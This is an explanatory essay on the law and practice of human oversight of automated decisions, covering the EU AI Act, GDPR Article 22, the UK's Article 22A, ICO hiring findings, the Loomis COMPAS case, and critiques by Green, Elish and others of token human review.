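According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it cannot change what the system is for. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people, which a personal risk score does. A company therefore has less to gain from describing its score as a mere indication than it would under Article 22.

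The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider's main duty is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the official text as amended in July 2026. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
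- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Some of these measures will be part of the software. The provider can leave others to the deployer but must identify them before the system goes on sale. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to police or immigration authorities where it would be disproportionate under the law.

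Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

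These duties cover several of the conditions for good overrides, but they leave the hardest ones vague. Article 26 does not specify what share of errors overseers should catch. It also does not mention time, though a court could treat time as part of "support". It leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so one employer might give reviewers ten minutes per case while another gives them ten seconds.

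The duty on automation bias is particularly weak. The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, and a warning in the manual might be enough. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could be wrong, and most still followed its wrong instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also finds that the duty would be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a warning exists, but can't easily tell whether reviewers keep it in mind as they work.

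Providers may also lack the information they are supposed to pass on. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine hiring software that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The software company is responsible for meeting the high-risk rules, but the model's developer may not give it enough information to prove compliance. In that case, the recruiter receives a score that even the software company can't fully explain. OQ's bank had much the same problem with SCHUFA, though the hiring case involves one more company.

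These oversight duties do not yet apply to the systems that make or support most decisions about people. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few days earlier to postpone them. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Some systems already on the market by then will get a further grace period.

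The same amendment weakened a more general duty. Organisations once had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it sufficiently, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Some older tools may fall outside the Act because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A points table like Kentucky's might be one of them. Article 22 has no such limit, since it covers any automated processing of personal data.

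### What counts as meaningful involvement?

Until the AI Act's duties apply, much depends on how regulators interpret "meaningful" involvement under data protection law. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the most demanding definition. It defines oversight as meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions. The paper says it offers no legal interpretation, so its definition is advice that courts need not apply.

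Many of the bail judges who overrode their tool would not meet that definition, however carefully they thought about each defendant. An organisation would also need to know how its decisions turned out before it could tell whether its oversight was meaningful. That is sensible for an audit but hard to apply to one applicant who wants to know today whether a person decided the case.

The EDPS recommends a presumption of automation. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it made the decisions itself, and oversee it accordingly. Its paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The person overseeing the system needs a way to intervene, enough information, the power to override, and intentions that fit the role.

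Intentions matter because a reviewer who is otherwise well equipped may still put the employer's interests first. The EDPS describes experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

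The Dutch authority's paper focuses on whether reviewers can consider everything relevant to the decision, which may include facts that the program did not use. If they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one of the paper's examples, a program flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, a person's address is missing because the authorities are protecting them, and the program produces a wrong result because the field is empty.

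The paper also recognises how hard it is to defend such judgement against a number. An interviewer may think a candidate lacks leadership, then begin to doubt it because a program has rated the candidate's leadership 9 based on a cover letter. The interviewer can't express an impression as precisely as a score, though the score may have no better basis.

### Red, amber and green candidates

Findings by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) show that a single hiring process can include both human and automated decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment, covers employers who use software to score job applicants. Most of them thought the software only supported their decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that, in practice, these employers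 were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate and can open all their answers, but starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Green candidates in the same process may get a real human decision.

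The manager's behaviour is understandable, because if 300 of 500 applicants are red, spending five minutes on each one's answers would take 25 hours, while a ten-second glance at each would take 50 minutes. But nobody then reads the answers of good candidates whom the software has wrongly marked red, so these omission errors go undiscovered. An override rate for the whole process could hide the problem, since the manager may often disagree with the software about the green applicants.

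The ICO does not report how many of the employers worked this way, so these findings do not show how common the practice is. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37 percent of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

Under the ICO's test, human involvement is meaningful if, before the decision takes effect, somebody can really influence it and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Involvement is not meaningful if they apply the system's result without considering whether it is right. People who helped design the scoring model do not count, because they finished their work before anyone applied. Unlike the EDPS definition, this test can be applied to a single candidate, but a reviewer could pass it and still make the decision worse.

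The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

The same Act made automated decisions easier to justify. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions unless it uses sensitive data, such as health records. It must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. A British employer can therefore lawfully let software reject all the reds if it provides these safeguards. An employer that skips both the safeguards and the review breaks the rules, even if it believes that a click counts as a review.

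### A prison sentence in Wisconsin

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and its best-known ruling on scores took a very different approach. In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated his risk of reoffending as high, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

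Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret, and that the score described a group and not him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and the report containing the score must carry warnings about the score's limits.

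The court relied on the judge's freedom to give the score whatever weight it deserved. The sentencing judge had said that Loomis's sentence would have been the same without the COMPAS score. But nobody, including the judge, could check this, because the judge had already seen the score.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, drew its conclusion from what lenders usually do with a low score. To apply the same test, the Wisconsin court would have needed evidence of how often the state's judges depart from high COMPAS scores. That evidence might have favoured the state, since research has generally found that risk tools have modest effects in American courts. The two courts also differed on secrecy. Loomis never learned how COMPAS weighted his answers, but the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires a company to at least show its trade secrets to a regulator or judge.

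### Do these rules ask for something people can't do?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that both kinds of rule rest on a mistake. Ben Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on government algorithms, and found that they take three approaches:

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token human is enough to avoid the rule |
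| Stress that officials have discretion | 14 | People tend to override the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Nobody defines it, and its usual components are hard to achieve or do little good |

Green also thinks the right to ask for human intervention after an automated decision is inadequate. The affected person has to know about this right and use it after the harm has happened, and the official who then reviews the case may be no better at judging the algorithm.

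Green's second criticism is that if people can't catch an algorithm's errors, a rule that requires them to do so makes a bad tool look acceptable. An agency can answer every complaint about the tool by pointing to the official who has the final say. All ten of the documents about American criminal justice and child-welfare tools emphasised human discretion. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, acknowledged that the tool could make mistakes and advised staff to override it where appropriate.

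Green proposes requiring agencies to explain in writing, before they use an algorithm, why it suits the decision, and to provide evidence that it improves people's decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Some algorithms would be ruled out regardless of oversight, for instance because they violate fundamental rights.

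People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. Allegheny's staff often investigated families whose scores were wrongly low, which Green acknowledges, and the judges in the Wisconsin bail trial made fewer errors than their tool would have made alone. But the mixed results strengthen the case for demanding evidence that oversight works. If some offices oversee a tool well and others badly, a legislature can't assume that a new office will do it well.

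The harder problem is getting the evidence in advance. Allegheny County could not have shown before launch how its staff would respond to wrong scores. An agency could test its staff on closed cases, but the results may not apply to live ones. A randomised trial, such as the one in Douglas County, would be more convincing, but it means using the tool on some real families. Green's rule would have to allow limited trials, or it would block the best evidence.

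It would also hold new tools to a higher standard than existing practice. If an agency has never measured how well its staff decide without a score, rejecting a tool for lack of evidence leaves families with decisions that also lack evidence. Developers now replace language models so often that a two-year study might cover a model the agency no longer uses. An agency would need to repeat at least a short test after each major change.

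### Who takes the blame?

A reviewer who can't prevent errors may still be held responsible for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

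In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. As the EDPS notes, US investigators also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had given her a task people do badly, which was to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over in an instant.

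Office staff can end up in the same position. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, welfare staff were supposed to check computer-generated debt notices. Their managers set targets that favoured volume over accuracy, and many employees sent notices out without properly reviewing them. Disciplining those employees would have left the targets in place.

EU law partly avoids this, because the GDPR and Article 26 place their duties on the organisation and not on the individual reviewer. But the organisation can still blame its own staff, and a supervisor who expects to be blamed has one more reason to follow the score.

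An organisation's wording can make weak human oversight sound safe. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They trace the loop to robotics, where a controller receives information from sensors and sends instructions back to the machine. A loan decision has no such return path, so the applicant learns almost nothing from the phrase about what the person does. They suggest asking what effect the human has and whether there is evidence of it.

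The paper makes an argument about language and does not measure how often companies use the phrase misleadingly, but the incentive it describes is real. Under Article 22, an organisation that can call its process human avoids a ban, and British employers can avoid the duty to provide safeguards by doing the same.

The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price share many of these worries but draw a more hopeful conclusion. In a 2023 article, *Humans in the Loop*, they argue that lawmakers go wrong when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume the two will simply combine their strengths. They say lawmakers should instead decide what the person is for and regulate the person, machine and workplace together. The person might be there to correct errors, keep things running when the system fails, give reasons, treat people with dignity or slow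 the process down, though some are there only to take the blame.

This answers part of Green's criticism, because the evidence needed depends on the officer's role. If a benefits officer is there to catch wrong scores, the agency should have to show that officers catch them, and Green's demand applies in full. If the officer is there so that a claimant can explain the situation to somebody who listens, meeting the officer may be worthwhile even if it never makes decisions more accurate. The law could then require the meeting to happen before the decision, with an officer who has read the file and can change the result. But the agency could not cite such meetings as a safeguard against wrong scores.
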